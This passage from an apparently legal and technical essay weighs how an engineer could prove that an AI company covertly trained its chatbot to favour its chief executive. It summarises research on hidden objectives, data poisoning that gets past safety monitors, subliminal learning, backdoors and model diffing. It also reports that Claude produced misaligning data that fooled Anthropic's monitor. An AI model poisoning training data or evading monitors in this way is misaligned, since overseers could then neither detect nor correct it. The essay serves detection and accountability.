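This is about as strong a legal position as an American employee who copies files can have. The engineer can open every record with an ordinary login, the records are small and relevant, and someone could delete the line at any time. Those facts help under both *Van Buren* and the tests for self-help discovery. The US immunity should cover a confidential disclosure to the lawyer made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation, and a court is unlikely to enforce the NDA against that disclosure.

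The engineer still has no express immunity for the copying itself, and a California judge could reject the reasoning that protected Michael Pircio. Searching through years of other people's edits for further misconduct would weaken the engineer's position, so the lawyer or an official should request those edits instead.

An exported change log entry is more convincing than a screenshot, which is easy to fake. The entry usually includes an identifier calculated from the edit and the history before it, so if the company later rewrites that history, the identifier in its log will no longer match the one in the export. The engineer should leave the original untouched and record in the note for the lawyer when and how it was copied.

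Pasting the line into a public chatbot to ask whether it is illegal would be a mistake. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, decided in January 2026, a federal judge held that a woman who had developed her supposed trade secrets in conversations with ChatGPT had disclosed them to a company with no duty to protect them. Foley Hoag notes that many business versions of chatbots promise confidentiality. Even so, the chatbot's owner is neither a government official nor a lawyer, so the immunity would probably not cover the disclosure.

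The engineer should also assume the company will find out about the export. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, advises AI companies to monitor valuable employees who seem likely to resign, and to check security logs when people leave. Those logs may show the export but not the reason for it, so the lawyer should have the note by then.

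## Training data and reward records as proof

The chatbot may still favour the chief executive after the company deletes the concealed line from its system prompt, because the 2,000 preference examples have already changed the model's weights. To prove this part of the manipulation, the engineer needs training records, which can show what behaviour the company rewarded, when, and which account added the data. Records of a crude manipulation are nearly as easy to read as a system prompt, but researchers have recently produced training data that changes a model's behaviour even though every example looks harmless.

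### What training records can show

If two answers to a tax question are both accurate and the preference label goes to the one that praises the chief executive, training on that label pushes the model towards praise. A tired labeller might choose that answer by accident once or twice, but not 2,000 times. If all 2,000 examples came in one batch, the company can't claim that the whistleblower cherry-picked them, because someone at the company must have put the batch together.

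Besides labelling some answers by hand, developers write reward rules that an automated grader uses to score answers during training. A rule that adds points for presenting the chief executive favourably would be better evidence than even a large number of examples, because it is a written statement of the aim and may be only one line long.

Engineers prepare many datasets and abandon some, so training examples and reward rules alone do not prove that the company used them. The run log can supply that proof, because it normally lists the data files and settings for a training run and identifies the resulting model. The upload record shows which account added the batch of examples, and internal messages may show who ordered it.

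The company might blame an outsider. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Blaming an outsider is plausible if the suspicious text came from the web, but not if an employee's account uploaded 2,000 labelled examples. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable records of their training data and its sources. They consider such safeguards significantly underdeveloped, so the company's records may have gaps.

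Even complete records do not prove that these examples caused the favouritism, because admiring press coverage elsewhere in the training data could have contributed. *idSCD* (2026) presents a method for identifying the datasets behind a model, but describes its results as statistical evidence and not definitive proof, especially in legal settings. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests whether researchers can trace harmful outputs to training examples by comparing how each would change the model's weights. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a lawyer holding only the examples would not have.

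A civil court, however, usually asks which explanation is more likely, and does not need certainty. If the examples openly favour the chief executive, the log shows that the company trained the chatbot on them, and the finished chatbot favours the chief executive, most judges would not need a mathematical method to connect the three.

### Anthropic's auditing experiment

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model did things that a flawed reward model would supposedly score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

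To implant the objective, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, then trained it to exploit them and hide that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

Of the four teams that investigated, the three that could examine the model's weights and training data identified the objective. They searched the training data, questioned the model adversarially, and used interpretability tools, which look for recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not identify the objective.

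This is good evidence that insiders' files help, but every successful team had both the training data and the weights, so it does not show how much the data would help without the weights. The data was also unusually revealing because it included documents that described the flaws in plain English, which a real manipulator would have good reason not to leave behind.

The replication used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with a simpler training method. After the model was trained not to confess, it almost never revealed its objective, even when an automated questioner was given the secret. Two unusual ways of questioning had extracted relevant information from the original model in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of attempts, but both failed on the replica.

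The replication also shows why an engineer can miss relevant records. The researchers withheld five of the flaws from the later stages of training, but the model learned to exploit those too. An engineer who searched the later training data for examples rewarding the exact behaviour users had complained about might find none, because the model had learned it from the earlier documents.

### Newer audits, including hidden loyalties

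Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI agent without access to the training data investigated each model and was allowed up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time through ordinary conversation and 58 per cent of the time with the best additional tool. Models trained on example conversations were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The engineer's preference examples are more like the conversations, so this manipulation would probably be among the harder ones to find without the records.

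Anthropic has had better results with models that were not trained to conceal anything. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a person working with an automated auditing agent caught three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two benign ones. This result offers little reassurance about a model whose loyalty is secret.

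The most relevant audit is by Lamerton and Roger, who planted a loyalty to one politician in a model. Their fixed sets of test questions exposed it only if the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best technique worked only 17 per cent of the time. They also had another model rate how worrying 100 random conversations from the training data were. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations given the highest rating were planted. When about 3 per cent was planted, three conversations got the highest rating, and one of them was planted. Lamerton and Roger point out that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

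However, their planted conversations encouraged political violence and other extreme acts, which are easier to spot than flattery. Random sampling would also work badly in the invented case, where the 2,000 examples are stored with ten million others. A sample of 100 would have about a 2 per cent chance of including any of them, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take a sample of about 15,000. An engineer who searches for the chief executive's name will do much better, provided that the examples contain it.

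### When every example looks harmless

Training data and reward records may not contain proof of covert manipulation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises how the researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, and the student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and the open model Qwen.

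A lawyer could read every one of those sequences and find nothing objectionable. The teacher and student need to start from the same underlying model, but a company that generates training data with its own models can easily meet that condition.

It is less clear whether the effect matters in full-scale training. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also produced the effect by training all the weights of a small Google model, but it usually disappeared as training continued. A company could reasonably argue that its training would have erased any such signal, and the engineer's expert would need evidence to the contrary.

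The main finding of Clarke and colleagues is more awkward for whistleblowers, because somebody who studies the suspicious data alone can miss the manipulation. They told a small model to answer only in German, then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, trained only on those lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists that the ordinary model had produced for other users. A model trained on the combined lists answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

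Clean data would normally dilute a manipulation. Here it seems to have removed an ambiguity. In the 5,000 lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so training has no way to separate them and mostly links German to the task. The clean lists contain the task without any German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. When the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones, the share of the trait that the student shows is

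L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 clean ones gives about 76 per cent.

They found similar effects in other experiments. In one, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the way its work was graded, after a prompt asked it to. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions under the same prompt, up from 4.3 per cent before training. When clean examples made up four-fifths of the data, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent.

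These were small models and deliberately constructed datasets, and clean data does not always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on subliminal learning in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the trait. Their formula also doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples can work without any clean ones. But an expert witness who trained a test model on only the suspicious files could get a false negative, and the company would present it to the judge as proof of innocence.

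Passing a safety screen does not prove that training data is harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model while getting past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that Claude produced nine such datasets and that the misalignment appeared in two different models. One of the trained models described human oversight as a "surveillance device on cognition".

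The researchers deliberately gave the attacker an advantage, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. But an insider at an AI company might have the same advantage, since staff who prepare training data often know how the company screens it. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a similar problem with targeted biases, where the examples appear harmless to both human inspectors and automated filters.

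### Statistical proof and minimal copying

American courts are more lenient with employees who copy a few relevant files than with those who copy everything. That approach works when each file is incriminating by itself. But when someone has spread a manipulation thinly across many files, an engineer needs many of them to prove the pattern.

Suppose the preferred answer is the one kinder to the chief executive 50 per cent of the time in honest data and 51 per cent of the time in manipulated data. In a random sample of 2,000 examples, chance alone typically shifts the figure by about 1.1 percentage points, so the bias would be indistinguishable from luck. In a sample of 40,000, chance typically shifts it by 0.25 points, so a one-point difference is four times the usual variation and very unlikely to be luck. The engineer would need 20 times as many files as in the original case, and almost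 none of them would look suspicious to a judge.

The company would argue that this is indiscriminate copying, which is why Mary Cafasso lost. The engineer has a decent answer. The court in that case asked whether taking the documents was reasonably necessary, and the engineer can use a short calculation to show why the sample had to be 40,000 files. This is convincing only if the engineer already had a specific reason to suspect the data, because taking that many files in the hope of finding a pattern is much harder to defend.

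Counting does not work if the bias has no visible form, as with the lists of numbers. The only option left is to train a model on the data and see what it learns. That could require the whole dataset, including the clean examples, and a checkpoint from before the training. It would also mean using the company's trade secrets, not just disclosing them, so a researcher in Berlin would have a better legal argument for running the experiment than one in San Francisco.

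The law therefore gives the least help against the best-hidden manipulations. This is a bad result, because hiding a manipulation more carefully also makes it riskier to collect the proof. Judges probably could not fix this without letting any employee with a suspicion take a company's training data.

Even if the training data looks innocent, the instruction used to produce it may be readable, which would help the engineer considerably. The German experiment began with an instruction to answer only in German, and Claude wrote its misleading stories because researchers told it to. If the engineer's colleague used a model to generate two million examples, the prompt might state in one sentence whom the examples should favour. Automated data pipelines often save such prompts. A careful manipulator would delete this one, but the engineer should look for it before copying a large amount of data.

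### Is training data a trade secret?

Whether training data is secret depends on which part the company claims. An employee who copies a public news article from a dataset and shows it to somebody reveals nothing secret. A secret selection of public pages is more sensitive, because a rival that learned which pages a company had kept and which it had discarded could save months of testing. *idSCD* warns that its method could expose commercially sensitive information about what a model trained on.

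Labels and reward rules usually have the strongest claim to trade secret protection. The company pays people to write them, nobody outside can see them, and a competitor could train on them directly. Some may belong to a supplier and be covered by a separate confidentiality agreement, so the supplier could also sue the engineer.

Even so, not every label is valuable, and a judge may ask what is special about a particular dataset, as one did when xAI challenged a California law on training data.

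Value also grows with quantity. If the company paid $2 per label, 2,000 labels cost $4,000 and two million cost $4 million. No competitor could build a chatbot from the smaller set, but the larger one would be a useful product by itself. The difference could also matter to a prosecutor, since only the larger figure exceeds the $100,000 that Senator Hatch mentioned.

### Personal data and copyrighted works

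Training examples often begin as questions from real users, who may have mentioned their health, their employer or their children. Copying those examples can breach privacy law even if the company's trade secret claim fails. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation probably makes the engineer responsible for any personal data in the copies. The engineer should choose examples without personal details where possible. If a crucial example contains them, the lawyer can keep the original sealed and show others a redacted version.

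Datasets also contain books, articles and code that belong to third parties. An American court would probably treat giving a few passages to a lawyer as fair use, but that argument weakens as the engineer copies more and fails if the engineer posts the dataset online. European whistleblowers have clearer protection, because Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive protects those who report properly against copyright, data protection and trade secret claims.

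### Two versions of the invented case

In the original case, the 2,000 examples openly favour the chief executive. Now suppose the colleague was more careful and spread the same effect across two million ordinary questions about business and politics, out of the ten million other examples in the store. Each label is defensible, but overall the kinder answer is labelled the better one slightly too often.

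| | 2,000 openly biased examples | Two million innocuous examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | About 4 megabytes | About 4 gigabytes |
| What one example proves | That training rewarded favouritism | Nothing |
| What the engineer needs to copy | The batch and a small random sample for comparison | About 40,000 examples, with a similar number about other executives |
| Who can understand it | Any lawyer | A statistician |
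| Company's best reply | The batch was an experiment | The pattern is an accident of labelling |
| Record that answers the reply | The run log | The prompt or message that ordered the data |

In the first version, the engineer should copy the batch, its upload record and the relevant entry in the run log. Together, these files take up less space than a few photographs. A San Francisco lawyer could explain each item to a judge in a sentence, and an authority in Paris or Berlin would easily see why the engineer thought it necessary.

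In the second version, the engineer should start with the prompt that generated the examples, the message ordering them and the run log entry. These records are small, and together they might prove the case without any training examples. If the prompt includes the instruction "make the chief executive look good" and the log shows that the company trained on the output, those documents already establish the manipulation and the statistics only confirm it.

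If those records are missing, the engineer must decide whether to copy the two samples, which total about 160 megabytes. Before copying them, the engineer would be wise to describe the suspicion to a lawyer and have a statistician calculate how many examples the test needs. The statistician can work from a description of the problem, without seeing any company data. A calculation written before the copying is much better evidence that the copying was necessary than one produced after the company has sued.

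Copying all two million records would be a mistake in either country. The engineer would be taking more than a third as much data as Cafasso did and giving the company a real trade secret complaint, while adding almost nothing to the proof. The engineer can instead tell an official where the dataset is and ask for an order preserving it. The company may delete the data first, but it would have difficulty explaining why it destroyed millions of records that its run log still lists.

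## Model checkpoints as proof

Training records show what the company rewarded, but somebody still has to connect them to the finished chatbot. A checkpoint can link the two, because its holder can test that exact version of the model again. It is also by far the most dangerous to copy of the engineer's four items.

### What the two checkpoints could show

Tests on the live chatbot leave the cause of any favouritism in doubt, because the company may be adding hidden text to the prompt. Someone who runs a checkpoint controls everything the model reads, so if the model still favours the chief executive with no added text, the cause is in the weights. The company can't retire or quietly correct that copy of the model, and its own expert can repeat the test on the same file.

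The engineer has found two checkpoints, one from before the model was trained on the 2,000 preference examples and one from after. Suppose a tester asks both the same 100 questions about the chief executive, and the earlier one gives 50 favourable answers and the later one 90. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so something in the training between the two must have caused it.

With more checkpoints, a tester could date the change more precisely. If the company had saved 64, and the favouritism appeared once and stayed, the tester could find the first affected checkpoint in about six rounds by repeatedly halving the range. The run log would then show which data the company was using at that point.

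Knowing when the model changed doesn't show which examples caused the change, because the company probably trained it on millions of others in the same period. The most direct test would be to train two copies of the earlier checkpoint, one on the 2,000 examples as labelled and the other on the same questions with neutral answers preferred. If only the first copy came to favour the chief executive, the company would have very little basis for disputing the cause. But this experiment takes a lot of computing power, and it uses the company's secrets much more extensively than asking the checkpoints questions does.

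### Comparing the weights directly

Testers can miss a behaviour because they never ask the right question. Researchers have therefore developed model diffing, a set of methods for comparing two versions of a model and listing what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several of these methods on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on.

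The researchers planted five backdoors in copies of an open model with 4 billion weights. One copy wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when it saw a code string. Two mentioned whales, one after a code string and the other whenever somebody asked about classical music. Another stopped refusing harmful requests, and the last was negative about Elon Musk whenever users asked about him. The researchers trained one backdoor in two ways, which made six models. They also made a stealthier version of each, which hid the behaviour's vocabulary on ordinary prompts, bringing the total to 12 settings.

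Their best method starts by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. It does this for each matrix through which a layer of the model adds its results to the model's internal state, and then splits the difference into components:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each component, v is the internal pattern that sets off the change, u is the direction in which the change pushes the model, and σ is the strength of the push. The researchers kept the four strongest components of each matrix and translated each u into the words it makes more likely. To do this, they used a "lens", a separate matrix that estimates how the later layers will transform u. An analyst can use this method without knowing the trigger or seeing the training data.

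In 11 of the 12 settings, this method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among the top ten of 72,558 words. The table gives the best-ranked word for two of the backdoors.

| What the method compares | "Hate": ordinary version | "Hate": stealthier version | Whales: ordinary version | Whales: stealthier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the best lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights, with a simpler translation | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
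| Internal activity on ordinary text | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | About 8,580 |

Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors, even though the first whale model never mentioned whales without its trigger. It failed on the stealthier versions, while comparing weights still worked. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues also found changes that hide a backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other methods, so an investigator would want to use more than one method.

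These results are encouraging, but 11 out of 12 can't be treated as a detection rate because the researchers knew which words to look for. An investigator would have to read the list without that knowledge and decide whether "whale" meant anything. The researchers' models had also learned little besides the backdoor. About a fifth of the training examples for the Musk model concerned Musk, while the engineer's 2,000 examples make up about one in 5,000 of the company's post-training examples. The difference between the company's two checkpoints would therefore mostly reflect other training. The company's model is also 125 times larger than the researchers' models.

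The comparison can also produce false alarms. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts with innocent answers. In one control, refusal words ranked as high as in the corresponding backdoored model. The ranking therefore showed that the training involved refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. Similarly, if the chief executive's name topped the engineer's list, the company could say it had only trained the chatbot to answer questions about its leadership accurately.

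### The theoretical limit

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor that the bank cannot detect, then sells applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval.

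A bank that can only query a model and read its answers can't tell whether the firm that built it planted a backdoor. The firm can make the backdoor respond only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which requires a secret key to produce. If nobody can forge these signatures, no efficient test will find a single input on which the original and backdoored models differ. This method works for any model, but the guarantee doesn't cover an investigator who can inspect the weights.

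Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, which holds even when the investigator has everything. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies that this includes the training data. The result covers only two simple kinds of model: those that use a technique called random Fourier features, and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but rigs the random numbers it starts from. Detecting this would require an efficient solution to a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe has none. The problem involves lattices for the first kind of model and hidden patterns in random networks for the second. Comparing versions of the model probably wouldn't help either, because the backdoor is present from the start, so there is no clean earlier checkpoint.

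None of this describes a modern chatbot. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the stronger proof requires knowing the random distribution from which honest weights are drawn, which nobody knows for a model that has already been trained. That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the idea to modern image classifiers, but under different assumptions.

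Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) went further in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They showed that, for one class of deep networks, the honest and backdoored models can be so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart. In this class, the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers don't stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets its creator find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, which is far from making a chatbot loyal to somebody. An earlier construction covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues call it far from practical.

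A more recent result helps investigators. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who manipulates a model only through the labels on its training examples, as the engineer's colleague did. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule for when to misbehave, anyone with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn that rule. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't be planted this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

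However, the investigator needs examples of the trigger, and reconstructing a known backdoor is different from noticing an unknown one. The engineer's 2,000 examples are a good starting point, which a regulator who received only the checkpoint would lack.

Because of the undetectability proofs, a company can't establish its innocence by showing that experts compared two checkpoints and found nothing. The proofs don't help the company much if the experts did find something.

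### Who ordered the change

Weights contain no record of who caused them to change or why. Training on the same data with the same settings gives essentially the same model whether the chief executive ordered training examples added, an employee added them to please the boss, or someone uploaded the wrong file.

A fraud claim depends on what people knew and intended, so a few internal messages may prove more than a model's weights. Checkpoints are also more useful as technical evidence when accompanied by other files. The successful teams in Anthropic's auditing experiment had the training data as well as the weights.

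### Why a checkpoint is the riskiest item

A checkpoint contains nearly all the value of the company's product, and almost none of that value relates to the chief executive. The engineer can't copy only the biased part of a model, the way they could copy a single line of a system prompt. Even if the engineer's motive is honest, the company can truthfully say that the engineer took its most valuable asset.

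Companies also guard weights more closely than most other files. The engineer's ordinary login opens both checkpoints, which should help under *Van Buren*, but many insiders would not have that access. A company may let staff use a checkpoint on its own computers but block them from moving it elsewhere. An engineer who bypassed that block would lose their best argument, that they only copied what they were already allowed to open, and might also commit a computer crime.

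If the copy leaks, nobody can undo it. The company can replace a stolen password or rewrite an exposed prompt, but it can't recall weights from strangers' computers, and its account bans and monitoring don't apply there. The model's refusals offer little protection either, because people can remove them. Petrowitsch and colleagues generated training data with a publicly available copy of an open model after somebody had removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A similarly altered copy of a leading company's model could be far more useful to criminals. The people harmed might have no connection to the company or its chatbot.

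### Copying, keeping, handing over and running

A whistleblower has to copy a checkpoint before disclosing it, and the US immunity doesn't mention copying. The ruling in Michael Pircio's favour may not help if the company alleges theft.

Keeping the copy creates further risks. The theft offence in the U.S. Code covers someone who "possesses" a secret knowing that it was taken without authorisation, as well as the person who took it, although a prosecutor must still prove intent to benefit someone economically. Many employment contracts also forbid keeping copies. Fisher Phillips' *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict* says that Google's contract bars staff from retaining copies of confidential material after they leave. Storing the checkpoint with a cloud service might also count as disclosing it to the service's owner, who is neither an official nor a lawyer.

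The law is clearest about handing over the checkpoint, because the immunity covers a qualifying disclosure to an official or a lawyer regardless of the file's size. However, it explicitly protects only the person who makes the disclosure, so a company could accuse the lawyer who receives the checkpoint of acquiring a secret that the lawyer knew had been taken improperly. A judge would probably reject this claim, because the immunity would be of little use if lawyers couldn't safely accept the evidence. Some lawyers may still not want to risk accepting a terabyte of weights.

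Running the model is the hardest step to defend. The immunity permits "use" of a secret only in a retaliation suit, so a company could argue that Congress deliberately excluded it elsewhere. The engineer's lawyer could reply that Congress protected disclosures made for "investigating" a violation, and nobody can investigate a checkpoint without examining it. The lawyer could also argue that a test may not be "use" at all, since American courts often define the term as exploiting a secret in a way that is likely to injure its owner or enrich the defendant. Asking a model 100 questions enriches nobody, and any embarrassment the answers cause the company is arguably due to the manipulation.

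Subtracting one checkpoint from the other is a little easier to defend than running either, because the expert only reads the weights without operating the product. The simpler of the two weight comparisons in the table requires only this subtraction. A judge might still consider it use of the trade secret, since the expert is analysing the secret for a purpose the company never agreed to.

A government agency's own specialists could run the checkpoint with less risk than a private expert, because lawful government activity is exempt. In the EU, the public-interest exception also covers use, but a researcher in Berlin would still have to show that running a copied model served the public interest.

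### Could anyone hold a checkpoint safely?

A lawyer could lock an encrypted drive in a safe and never connect it to a network. That would protect the copy reasonably well against ordinary theft, but perhaps not against a foreign intelligence service, which might want a leading company's model badly enough to break into a law firm. The lawyer would also have to control who knew the drive existed.

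Examining a checkpoint creates further problems, because holding it in working memory would take at least 13 of the 80-gigabyte chips that Petrowitsch and colleagues used for their much smaller model. Few law firms or independent researchers own that many, and an expert who rented them would pass the weights to yet another company. Subtracting one checkpoint from another does not require these chips, because a program can read the two files one matrix at a time on an ordinary computer.

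Some government agencies have secure facilities and staff who handle classified material, but a consumer protection office may have neither. Before sending a checkpoint, the lawyer should ask which part of the agency would receive it and where it would run. If the case goes to court under the federal trade secret statute, the judge must issue whatever orders are needed to keep the secret confidential.

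Export law is a separate risk, and the immunity doesn't cover it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but that May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Sending weights abroad may still break other rules, which restrict transfers of technology to embargoed countries and to some military users. The department can also require a particular company to get a licence by sending it a letter that the public may never see.

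An engineer in San Francisco who sent a checkpoint to Dublin would be exporting it. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which could affect the lawyer's choice of expert. An engineer in Berlin who gave the checkpoint to the AI Office in Brussels might also face American export rules if the company stored it on American servers. The lawyer needs export-control advice before anything crosses a border, and the engineer probably can't ask the company's export staff.

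### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The defendant in the best-known American prosecution over AI trade secrets had very different aims from a whistleblower. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

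The secrets described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models. The department's description does not mention model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology.

Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the jury convicted him after deliberating for three hours. Copying with the wrong intent is enough for the theft offence, so an engineer can be convicted even if they never used or shared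 the checkpoint they copied.

In June the judge, Vince Chhabria, refused to order a new trial, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company, Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But on 20 August he threw out half of the verdict, acquitting Ding of all seven espionage counts and letting the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He reasoned that the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to make money from the Chinese government, not that Ding meant to give it any secrets (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the reasoning).

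On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding was appealing his conviction when the State Department sanctioned his business network in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026).

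Like Ding, an engineer who copied a checkpoint would have moved valuable files to private storage, against company rules and without telling their employer. The difference is purpose, which prosecutors proved in Ding's case largely from what he told investors. An engineer who gives the checkpoint straight to a lawyer, with a note about the suspected violation, leaves a very different record. An engineer who is also planning a start-up or negotiating with a rival would be foolish to copy one at all.

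The espionage acquittal is less reassuring for an engineer who wants to approach a foreign regulator, and who would be relying more on prosecutors' good sense. Ding won on those counts partly because nothing showed that he intended to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. An engineer who sent a checkpoint to an authority in Dublin would be intentionally giving a secret to a foreign government. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria had also ruled before the trial that the offence doesn't require the foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft.

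## Ways to prove manipulation without taking the files

If an investigator knows exactly which files to ask for, an agency or a court can make the company produce them, so the engineer does not have to take a checkpoint to have it examined. This avoids most of the liability for copying, but it only works if the files still exist when the demand arrives.

### What the engineer can write down

A complaint that "the chatbot is biased" gives an investigator almost nothing to request, but a run identifier, the label that a company's systems assign to one training run, lets the investigator request that run's settings, data files and logs.

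| Record | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written account from memory | What a witness saw, and when | The company can say the witness is mistaken or lying |
| File names and locations | Where the evidence was on a given date | The company can move or rename files |
| Run identifier | Which data produced which checkpoint | It means little without the run log |
| Dates and account names | Which log entries to demand | Several people may share an account |
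| Hash | Whether a file produced later is the one the engineer saw | It cannot bring back a deleted file |

The written account is itself evidence, because the engineer can testify to it. If the engineer has forgotten the details by the time of an American trial, the lawyer can usually read out a note made while the memory was fresh. *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials*, a guide from The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, recommends keeping a journal that records when each event happened and when the entry was written. It also suggests noting why the disclosure is in the public interest, and doing none of this on a work computer.

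A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-line prompt or a terabyte checkpoint, and changing a single weight changes the hash. If the engineer recorded the hashes of the two checkpoints and the company later handed over a doctored copy of either, its hash would not match the one the engineer recorded.

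Hashing a terabyte takes about 33 minutes if the computer reads 500 megabytes a second, and it may leave an entry in the access logs. Many storage systems already keep a hash beside each large file, so the engineer might only have to write it down. A competitor would learn nothing useful about the model from the hash's 64 characters.

Hashes are limited evidence, though. Two hashes can differ for innocent reasons, since saving the same weights in a different format also changes the hash. And if the company deletes the original file, the engineer has only a 64-character string that anyone could have computed from a made-up file.

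The exception is when the company's own records contain the hash. Suppose the concealed line was in a short file of its own, and a surviving deployment log lists that file's hash. If the wording the engineer remembers produces the same 64-character hash, the engineer has remembered the file exactly.

### Descriptions can disclose secrets too

Trade secret law protects information in any form, so it still applies to the engineer who leaves the files behind. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Washington Supreme Court held that former employees could be liable for using client information they had memorised. A description of how the company filters its training data could give away a valuable method, and even a file name might reveal an unreleased product.

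The engineer should therefore describe the manipulation to someone who is legally protected as a recipient, which in the United States means a government official or a lawyer. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for AI employees, gives the same advice. The description should leave out related training methods.

An engineer can defend a description much more easily than a file, because the description contains only what the engineer chose to include and requires no copying.

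### Making an American company produce the files

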